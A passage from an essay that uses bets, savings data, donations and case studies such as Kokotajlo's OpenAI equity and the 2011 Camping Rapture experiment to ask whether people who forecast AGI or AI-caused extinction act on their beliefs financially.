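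Bets settled by official statistics leave less to argue about. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* records a bet on US growth between William MacAskill's side and its opponents. The bet compares output per person with its highest level up to a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count as people, even if government statisticians one day include AI systems in the population. The drawback of this precision is that a forecaster could be sure of AGI by 2030 and still doubt that output per person would jump by 15% in a year. In his bet with Holden Karnofsky on world output, Caplan has promised to try to include "weird" production that official figures might miss, such as things AIs build in outer space. That keeps the bet closer to what Karnofsky believes, but he has to trust his opponent as a judge.

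Some bets end when the loser concedes. In 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* to bet against people who expected extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years, and two people accepted. Barnett conceded early, in March 2023, because he thought he could only win on a technicality, which didn't interest him. Besiroglu conceded that December. The two acceptances count against the claim that people with short timelines never back them with money.

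### Odds that include the value of money

A forecaster can build the marginal value of money into the odds of a bet. Suppose a forecaster with credence p wins W dollars if AGI arrives and loses L if it doesn't. Let m now stand for the value of a dollar when the forecaster wins, relative to its value when they lose. Leaving out risk aversion, the bet is worth taking when

p / (1 − p) × m > L / W.

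The break-even credence can move a long way as m falls:

| Bettor and stakes | m = 1 | m = 0.5 | m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: $1,000 to win $5,000 | 17% | 29% | 67% |
| MacAskill: $10,000 to win $40,000 | 20% | 33% | 71% |
| Brundage: $20,000 to win $2,000 | 91% | 95% | 99% |

The right m depends on the bettor. Karnofsky also wins if world output halves, when money would be scarce and his m could be well above 1. If MacAskill wins, his opponent will give the $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, so his m depends on how useful such charities would be during an economic explosion. They might have more to do than ever, or it might be too late for them to help. The entries in Brundage's column treat the sums as ordinary winnings and losses, which is only roughly accurate because of his pledge to donate.

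Prepaid bets have the same problem in reverse, because the pessimist repays only if the world survives. If Yudkowsky expected each dollar to be worth one and a half times as much in 2030, perhaps because AI had taken people's jobs, his break-even probability would rise from 35% to 57%.

The formula applies to reputation too. A reader of Econlib (2010) defended Caplan's small stakes by arguing that an academic's reputation is worth far more than $100. But if Yudkowsky is right about extinction, nobody will survive to credit his forecast, whereas Caplan's reputation can benefit for years if he is right. A public extinction bet can damage a pessimist's reputation after the deadline, but can improve it only before then, by drawing attention to the danger or showing that the pessimist is serious.

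### Betting on something related

A forecaster can avoid some of these difficulties by betting on an event that AGI or extinction would make more or less likely. *You can't really bet on doom* recommends such intermediate bets because a pessimist who has been right about other things will be more convincing. But a bettor can win one for reasons that have little to do with the future of AI. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a wager on the revenues of three prominent AI companies. One side put the chance of a crash at about 25%. The other put its own chance of losing at 4%, mostly because one company might collapse through fraud or internal turmoil.

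In 2026 the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen proposed that pessimists bet that protective policies will be adopted, such as a federal moratorium on data centres before 2030 or a US–China agreement on advanced AI. If the policy is adopted, the pessimist wins money in a world that is more likely to survive. If it isn't, the money they lose probably wouldn't have been useful for long anyway. The other side only needs a view on what Congress will do, not on extinction.

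Suppose a pessimist gives the moratorium a 10% chance of passing. She thinks there is an 80% chance that money will still be useful later if it passes, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Counting only money she can still use, a contract that pays $1 if the moratorium passes has an expected value of 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 cents, and a dollar she keeps has an expected value of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26 cents. She should therefore pay at most 8 / 26 of a dollar, or about 31 cents, for the contract, which is well above the 10 cents that her probability alone would suggest.

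Lermen is right that this gives both sides a reason to trade, but the trade is much less useful as a test of sincerity. The 31 cents is the bettor's probability of a moratorium *given that money stays useful*. It would be the same if she cut both survival figures to a tenth, to 8% and 2%. That change would raise her probability that money will become useless from 74% to 97%, so her bet can't distinguish the two cases. Someone who considers extinction equally likely with or without a moratorium gains nothing from the scheme, however frightened they are.

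One commenter also argued that money for reducing AI risk is most valuable when policy is nearly good enough, and worth little if excellent laws pass or if nothing comes close. Someone who would donate their winnings to that cause might not know which side of the bet to take. Lermen replied that he meant the private value of money. That is a fair answer for someone who plans to spend the winnings on themselves, but not for a campaigner like Colbourn. Another commenter noted that a $100 bet on a moratorium is also a $100 bounty for anyone who blocks it, and ties up money that could have gone to the campaign. A $100 bet is too small to influence Congress, but the objection would matter if pessimists bet millions.

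A third commenter worried that such bets would spoil the market as a forecast of policy, since anyone who read the pessimist's 31 cents as a 31% chance would be badly misled. Another suggested betting on signs of danger instead, such as AI causing more than 0.001 deaths per 100,000 people. That is about 80 deaths worldwide, so a person could expect to win without worrying about extinction.

### Accepting and refusing

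Accepting a bet is better evidence of sincerity when the bet would have cost a disbeliever a lot. Yudkowsky's bet would have cost a disbeliever about $55, and Colbourn's about €8,600 in 2024 money, even if the whole €10,000 for PauseAI is counted as a gain to Colbourn. Few people would pay that much to appear worried, so Colbourn's acceptance is decent evidence that he expects a catastrophe. It is weaker evidence that his credence is above 46%, because he also valued the publicity and the early donation.

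In 2025 Grilo offered to bet $10,000 at even money that superintelligent AI would not arrive by the end of 2028. When nobody accepted, he thought the more likely explanation was that people didn't believe in short timelines. A reader with short timelines pointed out that many such people expect superintelligence to be a disaster, so they would win just as money stopped being useful. The reader would also refuse to take $10,000 in advance and repay $20,000, but would start to consider repaying $15,000. If money could otherwise earn 2% a year, those terms break even at extinction probabilities of 46% and 28%. An observer can get a rough range for someone's extinction probability by asking about several repayment amounts, but can infer almost nothing from a single refusal.

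Sceptics refuse bets too. Before he met Grilo, Colbourn spent nearly a year on X offering to take up to $250,000 and repay double in five years. He found one taker, for about $30. The sceptics who saw the offer and declined probably doubted that Colbourn would pay, or didn't want to tie up their money with a stranger. By the critics' reasoning, though, their refusal would show that they doubted humanity would last five years.

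Refusing a prepaid extinction bet is especially weak evidence of insincerity, because anyone with savings or access to cheaper loans should refuse it at any credence. Refusing a bet on MacAskill's terms is harder to excuse, because no money is due until the result is known. Someone who gives such explosive growth a 70% chance should refuse only if they distrust the other side, can't afford to lose, or expect a dollar to be worth less than about 11% as much to them after winning as after losing. A person who expects extinction soon after the boom might well value a dollar that low, but this would be much harder for someone who expects AI to make the economy boom and leave many people out of work.

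## Social conformity and financial inertia

Some forecasters would be better off spending more and saving less if their forecasts are right, and they can afford to, but they carry on as before. They may still be sincere, because people care how their choices look to others and most people are slow to change their finances for any reason.

### Keeping a conventional plan

Someone who expects an ordinary future can copy their parents and colleagues by joining the pension scheme, buying a house and taking out life insurance. Nobody has a ready-made plan for AGI in 2031, so a forecaster who expects it would have to invent one. People are also likely to blame someone more for losing money on an eccentric plan than for losing the same amount in a standard pension fund.

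Families make unusual financial plans even harder to carry out. Suppose one partner thinks there is a 50% chance that the couple's savings will be useless, and the other is sure the savings will be needed. If the couple weigh the two views equally, they plan on a 75% chance that the savings will matter. In the two-period model with a γ of 2, they save 46% of their wealth. The worried partner alone would save 41%, and a couple with no worries about AI would save 50%. An observer of the joint account therefore sees a compromise between the two partners' beliefs.

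In *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a LessWrong thread, a doctor in India thought they would more likely than not be dead by their forties. They kept working and saving, mainly in case AGI came slowly and put people out of work first, but they also joked that their parents would disown them if they stopped. Another commenter considered dropping a plan to build up savings and retire early, then kept it because they would feel anxious without a nest egg, a benefit they would get even if they never spent the money. By contrast, one commenter who had made large sacrifices to retire early now spent more freely, and another saw no point in planning for retirement at all. These are anonymous reports from people who chose to answer, so they don't show how common each response is.

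### The double bind

Forecasters who want to persuade others have an extra reason to look conventional. Suppose a legislator asks an AI researcher whether she saves for retirement. He may doubt that she believes her own warning if she does, but if she has spent her pension on travel and a remote cabin stocked with food, he may dismiss her as a fanatic.

The two reactions are consistent, since one concerns her sincerity and the other her judgement. But the legislator can't reasonably count both answers against the forecast itself. Suppose he gives the forecast a 20% chance before asking, and thinks it 70% likely that she saves normally. If hearing that she does would lower his credence to 17%, hearing that she doesn't must raise it to 27%, because the two results have to average out to the credence he started with:

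0.7 × 17% + 0.3 × 27% = 20%.

If he would trust the forecast less after either answer, he should have trusted it less before he asked.

A forecaster can face this bind even when each critic is consistent, because different audiences want different things. Caplan respects pessimists who borrow and bet, while many officials and funders would be wary of them. A campaigner who needs legislators' votes more than Caplan's respect has a reason to keep their pension. Others have made the opposite choice. Greg Colbourn accepted his €10,000 bet partly to show how serious he was, and Nate Soares let a journalist report that he had stopped paying into his retirement account.

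Conformity explains visible choices much better than private ones. Neighbours and colleagues can see a person's house, job and children's schools, but usually not their pension contributions, brokerage account or put options, which are mostly what the critics ask about. A single forecaster could halve their voluntary saving without anybody noticing. Well-known advocates are a partial exception, because they can expect journalists to ask and lying would harm them greatly. Conformity may better explain why Bloom's professor avoided the questions than what was in his accounts.

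### How far beliefs reach portfolios

Inertia affects private choices too, and economists have measured it in people whose sincerity there is little reason to doubt. In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2019) asked American clients of Vanguard, one of the world's largest investment firms, every two months what return they expected from the stock market over the next year. They then matched the answers to the same clients' holdings and trades. The revised version covers 46,419 responses from February 2017 to June 2020. The average respondent was 60 years old and held $520,000 at Vanguard, so most had good reason to pay attention to their investments.

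An investor who expected shares to return one percentage point more held, on average, only 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolio in shares. The formula already used for dividing savings between shares and bonds predicts a much larger difference. With a γ of 4 and the same typical swing of 20% a year, one extra point of expected return should raise the holding by

1 / (4 × 0.04) = 6.25 percentage points.

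Risk aversion alone can't explain the gap. The coefficient of risk aversion (γ) would have to be about 36, and people that cautious would own hardly any shares, whereas the respondents held 67.5% of their portfolios in shares. Careless or imprecise survey answers explain some of the gap. When Giglio and colleagues corrected for this by measuring each person's expectation in two ways, the response rose to about 1.2 points, still less than a fifth of the prediction.

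The respondents also seldom traded much. In about 70% of the intervals between a person's survey answers, their trades shifted the portion they held in shares by less than one percentage point. Changes in their expectations didn't predict when they would trade, but when they did trade, their expectations helped predict whether they bought or sold, and how much. When the market crashed in March 2020, the average expected return fell by more than four points. Under the formula, investors should have cut their shareholdings by about 25 percentage points, but they changed them only slightly.

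We can apply these numbers to Cowen's demand that people worried about AI bet against the market. For an investor with a γ of 2, a 2% yearly chance of an AI warning that halves share prices justifies cutting shares by about 20 percentage points, or about $100,000 of a $500,000 portfolio. The same fear lowers the expected return by about one percentage point a year, so someone who responded like the average Vanguard client would sell between $3,500 and $6,000. They might sell somewhat more, because the perceived chance of a crash also affects what people hold. Even so, a critic looking at the account would probably notice no change, and would be wrong to conclude that the fear was fake.

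### Pensions that nobody chose

Inertia is even stronger in retirement saving. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reviews 25 years of research on employers enrolling staff in a pension unless they opt out. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that had started doing this. Among employees who had been there for 3 to 15 months, participation rose from 37% to 86%. Nearly two thirds of those enrolled automatically had stayed in the plan without changing their contribution rate or their investments.

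Another employer raised its default contribution from 3% to 6% of pay. Among employees with 15 to 24 months' service, 24% contributed at the 6% rate under the old default and 49% did under the new one. So a critic who learns that a forecaster puts 6% of their salary into a pension also needs to know the employer's default.

Employees often want to change how much they save but don't. In a 2001 survey at a large American employer, 68% of employees thought they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% did. Procrastination is a more likely explanation for the other 21% than insincerity, which the critics' reasoning would imply. At a company that required new staff to choose a contribution rate by a deadline, participation after three months was 28 percentage points higher than when staff could put the choice off.

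*Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) tested the causes in an experiment in Afghanistan that randomly assigned employees to different versions of a savings account linked to their salaries. Enrolling employees by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50% match on their savings did. The paper attributes most of the effect to present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits, and to the mental effort of thinking through different savings scenarios. That effort is unusually hard for a forecaster who has to weigh extinction, abundance and unemployment.

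### Saving after bad news about survival

People who expect to die soon may find the choice between pension rates trivial. People in Malawi and carriers of the Huntington's disease gene do seem to plan differently depending on how long they expect to live, but records of people who receive serious diagnoses are less consistent.

*What Can Shocks to Life Expectancy Reveal About Bequest Motives?* (Kværner, 2016) linked cancer diagnoses in Norway to tax records. Treatment there is almost free, so medical bills can explain little of any change in wealth. Of the single people who received a poor prognosis in 2010 and survived to the end of that year, about 55% were alive two years later. Their risk of death was therefore about 26% a year, nearly four times the yearly risk implied by a forecast of a 50% chance of extinction within ten years.

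By the end of the year after the diagnosis, couples in which someone had a poor prognosis held about 7% more financial wealth than comparable couples without a diagnosis. Single patients spent more, and their financial wealth fell by about 15% relative to that of couples with a diagnosis. Single patients aged 75 to 85 cut their financial wealth by about 63%, while those aged 30 to 44 responded much like couples of the same age, who saved more.

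Kværner's explanation is that the couples save for the partner who will be left behind. *How large are bequest motives?*, Kværner's later study of 700,000 people, found that bad news about life expectancy makes parents more likely to give money to their children, and makes the gifts larger. Providing for survivors can't explain why forecasters who expect everyone to die would save. The young single patients are a closer match for those forecasters, but illness may have made it harder for the patients to enjoy spending or threatened their wages, and a healthy forecaster has neither problem.

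Fernström (2018), in *Dying and Dissaving*, used Swedish records on a random fifth of the population to measure how much people saved each year after their chances of survival fell. The old, poor and sick saved more, while the young, rich and healthy saved less. Saving fell among people whose financial wealth could cover at least two years of spending. Parents didn't cut their saving, which fits Kværner's account, but single people increased theirs more than people with a partner did, which contradicts it. Both papers are preliminary drafts, so the disagreement may be due to differences in method. Fernström's result for the young, rich and healthy counts against the inertia excuse, because many AI researchers were all three when they formed their forecasts.

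### What doing nothing costs

Inertia is a reasonable excuse only when doing nothing loses little money. In *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, Choukhmane (2025) used data from more than 100 American retirement plans and a British panel to estimate that people behave as if changing their pension saving costs them about $250. Earlier studies put the figure in the thousands of dollars, which Choukhmane considers too high because workers who contribute nothing now can make up for it by contributing more later.

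The $250 can be compared with what a sincere forecaster loses by not adjusting. Take someone in the two-period model with $100,000 who keeps saving half of it after adopting an extinction forecast. Their loss is the amount they could give up and still be equally well off by their own forecast, if they divided the rest in the best way. If p is again the probability that savings will matter and γ is 2, the loss as a fraction of wealth is

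1 − (1 + √p)² / (2 × (1 + p)).

The corresponding calculation for a γ of 4 gives somewhat smaller losses:

| Probability that savings will be useless | Loss from doing nothing, γ = 2 | Loss from doing nothing, γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $70 | $35 |
| 50% | $2,900 | $1,500 |
| 90% | $21,300 | $12,200 |
| 99% | $40,100 | $28,100 |

At a probability of 10%, the forecaster loses less by leaving their finances alone than changing them would cost, so doing nothing is sensible. At 99%, the loss is more than a hundred times the cost of changing. Working out a new financial plan takes more effort than filling in a pension form, but few people would value the extra effort at tens of thousands of dollars.

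At even odds, waiting one more year costs about $150 to $290 if the loss builds up evenly over ten years. That is close to the cost of making the change, so a forecaster can reasonably put it off each year and still lose a few thousand dollars by the end of the decade.

Inertia also becomes a weaker explanation over time. Choukhmane found that automatic enrolment raises saving much less after 36 months than after 12. Beshears and colleagues report that the gap in participation between automatic and voluntary enrolment was 50 to 67 percentage points after six months, and still 31 to 34 points after three years. Inertia can thus easily explain why someone who adopted a short timeline last spring hasn't changed their savings. It can also explain this for some people who adopted one in 2023, but it is a weak explanation for someone who has argued for a short timeline since 2015.

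Critics could learn more from decisions that a forecaster had to make anyway. In periods when Vanguard clients traded, changes in their expectations affected their shareholdings about one and a half times as strongly if they had also moved in new money worth at least 20% of their existing balance. An AI researcher who has just sold shares in a newly listed employer has to put the proceeds somewhere. If she forecasts extinction within five years but spends all the proceeds on an annuity that starts paying when she turns 65, inertia doesn't explain her choice.

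### Inertia or a weak belief

A weak response can also mean that the person has little confidence in the belief. In the Vanguard survey, people who were extremely confident in their expectations adjusted their holdings almost twice as much as people with little confidence in theirs. In standard theory, confidence shouldn't matter much, because someone deciding how much to save needs only the probability. In practice, people seem to discount numbers they don't trust, including their own. A forecaster who says 50% may have no better estimate to offer and still be reluctant to make big changes in their life because of it. They are sincere about the number, but the critics are right that it has little influence on what they do.

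Inertia should affect all of a forecaster's finances, so one way to separate it from a weak belief is to look at how they handle the rest of their money. The Vanguard clients who traded often, logged in often, were extremely confident and held tax-advantaged accounts adjusted the share of their portfolio in stocks by about 3.6 percentage points for each extra point of expected return. That estimate is imprecise, but it is about three times the average and more than half of what the formula predicts. Inertia is a much weaker excuse for someone who manages money this actively. If a forecaster moves their savings to another bank for an extra half a percent of interest, but hasn't changed how much they save since putting extinction at 90%, inertia doesn't explain the lack of change.

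## Spending on others instead of oneself

A forecaster can change their finances a great deal without doing anything critics look for. Caplan wants pessimists to borrow and enjoy their final years, which assumes they care mainly about their own spending. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone, but that work done now could prevent it, may prefer to fund that work. They could give away what they used to save and live exactly as before.

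Nate Soares is closer to this description than to Caplan's. He left Google for a nonprofit that works on the problem. In a podcast interview reported by Gioino, he said he does everything he can to prevent extinction, which he doesn't consider inevitable. When the host asked what he would fund with an unlimited budget, he said he would buy the chip supply chain and stop selling to AI developers. His career has also benefited him, bringing a salary, a presidency and a widely read book.

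### Where the next dollar goes

Suppose a donor has a dollar left after paying for a comfortable life. She can spend it on herself, give it now to a group working to reduce the risk from AI, or invest it and give it to the same group in ten years. Suppose also that a dollar given now does one unit of good, and that she values spending it on herself at half a unit.

If investments earn 5% a year after inflation, the invested dollar grows to 1.05¹⁰ = $1.63 in ten years. But it helps only if AGI hasn't arrived by then, because afterwards it is too late to influence how AGI turns out. If P is her credence that AGI will arrive within ten years, the invested dollar is worth 1.63 × (1 − P).

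| Chance of AGI within ten years | Spent on herself | Given now | Invested, then given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 1 | 1.47 |
| 39% | 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.16 |

She should invest the dollar if her forecast is below about 39% and give it away immediately if it is above that. Spending it on herself is never the best choice, so a change in her forecast from 10% to 90% should show up in her charitable giving and investments, but needn't show up in her holidays or her car. The calculation depends on when AGI arrives, not on how likely it is to be fatal, so a short timeline is enough to make her give sooner.

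Altruism therefore explains a lack of indulgence much better than it explains a large investment account. In the two-period model, even a very pessimistic saver keeps something back for old age, but a donor has no similar reason to hold back money set aside for charity. One person's gifts are usually small compared with a cause's whole budget, so the last dollar does about as much good as the first, and a donor with a 90% forecast should give away the entire fund. If she is still building it up, her saving is harder to reconcile with her forecast than saving for retirement would be.

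She may be waiting because she expects researchers to keep learning which work is useful. If a dollar does 5% more good each year as a result, the break-even forecast rises from 39% to about 62%, and a donor whose forecast is 50% should wait. She may also want savings so that she can quit her job and do the work herself.

On the other hand, later dollars may do less good because the field will have more money. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, runs on a $36 million grant. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimated the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and reported that it depended on two companies going public. If that much new money halved the good a dollar would do ten years from now, the donor should give now even if she thought AGI impossible.

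The same reasoning can justify borrowing to give. Chow and colleagues point out that if markets underrate short timelines, philanthropists can borrow cheaply today to fund AI safety work. A foundation that can borrow for ten years at 3% above inflation should do so if it puts the chance of AGI within that time above about 26%, assuming a dollar does as much good now as later. Few individuals can borrow that cheaply, so this altruistic version of Caplan's demand for borrowing applies mainly to large foundations.

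### Trading for a cause

Cowen suggested on Marginal Revolution sending trading profits to Somalia. This is a good answer to worriers who say they have no use for money before the end, because an altruist always has a use for it. Altruists also have less reason than other people to be cautious. If the last dollar given does as much good as the first, the donor's risk aversion (γ) is close to zero for that money. A donor with a 70% credence who is offered an even-money bet should then stake nearly everything she means to give away.

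But people in Somalia also need money today. In the earlier example, a worrier who forecast a 40% chance of catastrophe within ten years spent $5,000 a year on puts and could expect $2,000 a year back from AI crashes. Leaving out crashes with other causes, he would get two and a half times as much money to Somalia by sending the $5,000 directly. At a forecast of 90%, the expected payoff was $8,200, so Cowen's plan would provide more than a direct gift.

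For a donor who wants to reduce the risk from AI, the value of the puts depends on how much good money could do during a warning period. At the 40% forecast, they are worthwhile only if a dollar would do at least two and a half times as much good then as it does now. A campaigner might believe that, since legislators may pass laws when frightened that they would otherwise reject, but someone who funds research that takes five years to produce results probably wouldn't.

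Some altruists follow a nearly opposite strategy and buy AI shares, so as to have more money to give if AI advances quickly. Philanthropists call this mission hedging: holding investments that do well when the problem they care about gets worse. Suppose a donor has $100,000 to give in five years and considers fast and slow progress equally likely. A broad index fund will grow to $130,000 either way. AI shares will grow to $200,000 if progress is fast and shrink to $50,000 if it is slow, an average of $125,000. If a dollar does three times as much good when progress is fast, the two choices compare as follows, counting in dollars given when progress is slow:

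- Index fund: 0.5 × $130,000 × 3 + 0.5 × $130,000 = $260,000
- AI shares: 0.5 × $200,000 × 3 + 0.5 × $50,000 = $325,000

The AI shares do 25% more good despite their lower average return. With these numbers, the shares do more good whenever a dollar does at least 14% more good under fast progress than under slow progress.

The funding wave that Stan describes makes even this doubtful. If AI companies boom, many people who want to pay for safety work will become rich at the same time, and another $200,000 may hardly matter. If AI shares collapse, grants may become scarce when a small donor could keep a good research group running. A donor who expects this should avoid AI shares or even bet against them, although her forecast may be the same as that of a donor who buys them.

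An account full of AI shares looks the same whether the owner plans to give the profits away as a mission hedge or hopes to get rich. The difference should appear when the owner sells. AI has advanced very quickly since 2024, so a mission hedger who bought then and expects AGI by 2030 should already be selling shares and giving the money away. A hedger also needs time to spend the profits between the boom and the catastrophe, so they can't easily dismiss Cowen's puts by saying that the catastrophe will come without warning.

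### Kokotajlo's equity

Daniel Kokotajlo offers critics an example of a forecaster willing to lose money over AI. He joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress, and resigned in April 2024. The company's exit paperwork barred departing staff from criticising it, and anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity. Kokotajlo refused. He valued his equity at about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, and was prepared to lose all of it, according to a New York Times report in the NZ Herald. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity at about $2 million. On LessWrong, where simeon_c had proposed that funders reimburse him, Kokotajlo said it was 85% or more of his family's wealth. At the lower valuation, losing it would have left his family with at most $300,000.

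He seems to have kept the equity. After Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said that it had never taken back vested equity and never would, and promised to release former employees from the clauses. His keeping the equity makes little difference to the evidence, which depends on what he expected when he refused. On LessWrong he described the equity as something he "gave up", though one commenter doubted that OpenAI could legally defend taking it.

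At the time, Kokotajlo gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2027 and advanced AI a 70% chance of destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. If the 70% also applied to AGI that arrived by 2027, his forecasts implied a 35% chance of catastrophe by then. If money would be useless after a catastrophe and as useful as ever otherwise, the $1.7 million was worth about $1.1 million to him. The refusal therefore cost him roughly a third less than it would have cost someone who expected no catastrophe, but it was still very expensive.

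So he must have badly wanted what he got in return, which he described as the ability to criticise the company in future. His forecast gives him a reason to want that, but people without any such forecast have also criticised powerful employers. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, publicly accused the company of putting profit ahead of safety, for reasons unrelated to AGI.

Kokotajlo may have had less selfless motives too. One commenter in the thread argued that signing such an agreement should generally rule a person out of leadership in AI safety, and thought Kokotajlo had a decent chance of a leadership or policy role. On that view, refusing also protected his career. It brought him admiration, offers to raise money for him and the profile in TIME as well. He could have foreseen some of this, but he wrote in the thread that he was a bit scared of media attention, and a forum's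 approval is a small reward for giving up $1.7 million. Influence is a more plausible motive, though most people who would give up that much for influence over AI policy presumably care how AI turns out.

His refusal is therefore strong evidence that he was seriously worried about how OpenAI was developing AI. It doesn't show that he put the danger at 70%, since someone who put it at 20% and cared as much about speaking freely could have made the same choice.

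### Two months before vesting

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is harder to assess. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He kept his equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he still had a financial stake in the industry he was warning about.

An altruist with a short timeline wouldn't obviously leave at that point, since Coxon could have waited two months, collected the equity and given it to a safety group. But leaving early made him more credible, because he could say that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. His post about the resignation had over 115 million views by the time Mills spoke to him. If he wanted the warning to spread, giving up the equity may have helped more than donating it would have.

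In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt but criticizes his resignation as a media operation by effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time. Goertzel says Coxon belonged to this circle before he worked at either company. Even if Goertzel is right, planning doesn't imply insincerity, because someone who sincerely wanted to warn the public would also think about timing and press coverage. But a long history in the movement makes the resignation weaker evidence that something Coxon saw at Anthropic had raised his credence.

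Coxon had asked Soares for advice a day or two earlier. Soares suggested that he consider organising his coworkers instead of quitting, and later said he was "super glad" that Coxon had ignored him. Both feared extinction, but they disagreed about which act would do the most good. A critic therefore can't treat staying, collecting equity and arguing from the inside as a sign that an employee isn't worried.

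### What a gift can reveal

Observers can follow a large regular donation over time. If a safety researcher who earns $240,000 gives away a third of it, the $80,000 donation costs them $52,000 a year after tax, assuming it is deductible and their top tax rate is 35%. That is a lot to spend on colleagues' good opinion, though in a small field those colleagues may also decide on the researcher's next job or grant. Someone who turns down $240,000 for a job at $160,000 makes a similar sacrifice but has no receipts to prove it.

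Many effective altruists give a large share of their income to fight malaria and have no particular view on AGI. How much people give mostly shows how generous they are. Their forecast is more likely to affect where the money goes and how soon. If the researcher moved the $80,000 from malaria to AI safety after their credence rose, and emptied a fund they had meant to give away in the 2040s, those changes would be better evidence that they expect AGI soon than the fact that they give away a third of their income.

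The timing of donations matters for very rich donors too. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. A founder with $5 billion in equity would still have $1 billion, so the pledge need not reduce anyone's personal spending. If the founders expect AGI within a few years and want their money to influence how it goes, they should give most of it soon. Observers will be able to check whether they do.

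Even a well-timed gift implies only a low minimum for the donor's credence in catastrophe. Suppose the researcher thinks that, if AI is otherwise going to kill all 8 billion people, their $80,000 has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it. With a credence of p in that catastrophe, they expect the gift to save 8,000 × p lives. If malaria prevention saves a life for $5,000, the same money would save 16 people there, so AI safety looks better to them if p exceeds 0.2%. A researcher with a credence of 1% and another with a credence of 90% would both give the full $80,000 to AI safety, and nobody could tell them apart by their donations.

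Personal sacrifices usually reveal even less about when forecasters expect AGI. Before he joined OpenAI, Kokotajlo worked at an AI safety organisation and predicted that AGI might arrive in 2050. He later changed his forecast to a date more than twenty years earlier but still worked on the same problem, so his choice of field couldn't have shown which date he believed.

Running down savings is better evidence of when someone expects AGI. Suppose a campaigner with $300,000 in savings takes unpaid work and spends $60,000 a year. The money will last five years, which fits a belief that the next five years matter most. Spending at that rate fits less well with a forecast of AGI in 2050, unless the campaigner expects to find a well-paid job when the money runs out.

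## How people who expected catastrophe handled their money

Arguments about forecasters' finances usually depend on what a sincere believer would do, but some records exist of what a few groups and individuals did when they expected catastrophe. The best record is of people who expected the world to end on a particular Saturday in 2011, because a team of economists offered them money in the two weeks before that date.

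### Five dollars now or $500 later

Harold Camping, an elderly Christian broadcaster in California, taught that the Rapture would come on 21 May 2011. He said God would take the saved to heaven and leave everyone else to suffer on Earth until its destruction on 21 October. Camping calculated the year by adding 7,000 years to 4990 BC, his date for Noah's flood. His network, Family Radio, spent tens of millions of dollars on publicity, including 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries.

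Under this doctrine, money would be worthless after 21 May to both the saved and the damned. In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) used this to test whether Camping's followers meant what they said. On 8 and 15 May they invited people leaving Camping's Bible study in Alameda to take part in the study. On 14 May they did the same outside a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco, for comparison. Adventists also expect Christ to return soon, but they hold that nobody can know the date.

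Each participant received $5 in cash. They then saw a picture of 50 balls, each marked with an amount between $1 and $500, and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than another $5 that day. Anyone who preferred the $5 to all of them could circle a box instead. The researchers tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count and, if it did, drew a ball from a bag. A participant who had circled the amount on that ball got a cheque for it, dated four weeks ahead. Otherwise, the participant got a $5 cheque dated that day. Because the ball set the amount, nobody could get a better deal by exaggerating.

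The researchers surveyed 27 people at Camping's meetings and 29 Adventists. They excluded a mother and daughter who had discussed the choice and two visitors who were not followers, which left 23 followers. Of these, 22 refused to wait for any amount up to $500, and the other wanted at least $200 to wait. The minimum that Adventists would accept to wait had a median of $7 and an average of about $20.

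The researchers turned these answers into a minimum credence. Let v be the smallest later sum that a person accepts, p the probability that money will still be useful in four weeks, and δ the value the person puts on a dollar in four weeks if nothing unusual happens. Leaving out risk aversion, the person is indifferent when

5 = δ × p × v.

The median Adventist's answer gives a δ of 5/7, or about 0.71. For a follower with a v of $500, p is then 1.4%, which means a belief in the Rapture of at least 98.6%. The follower who would take $200 put it at about 96.5%. Most followers had told the researchers that they were certain, and their choices were consistent with that. *The demand for religious beliefs and the economics of faith* (2016), a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, also concluded that such groups "really mean it, at least in the experimental context", even though the followers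 had not shorted anything.

### Why the choice reveals more than a savings account

A savings account reflects its owner's beliefs, but also an employer's match, a spouse's opinion, a default nobody changed and the cost of withdrawing the money. These other factors had little effect on the choice in Alameda. Everyone had to choose actively, so inertia can't explain the answers. The researchers promised anonymity and tried to stop participants from talking to each other, so followers had little to gain by trying to impress the group. Choosing the $5 required no loan and couldn't ruin anyone.

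The doctrine also removed most of the usual ambiguity about the marginal value of money. Money would be worth nothing if the prophecy came true and as much as usual if it failed, so a follower's answer depended mainly on how likely they thought the prophecy was. The Adventists' answers helped account for other influences by showing roughly how much people with a similar faith wanted in return for waiting, and that people questioned outside a church would trust the researchers to honour a cheque.

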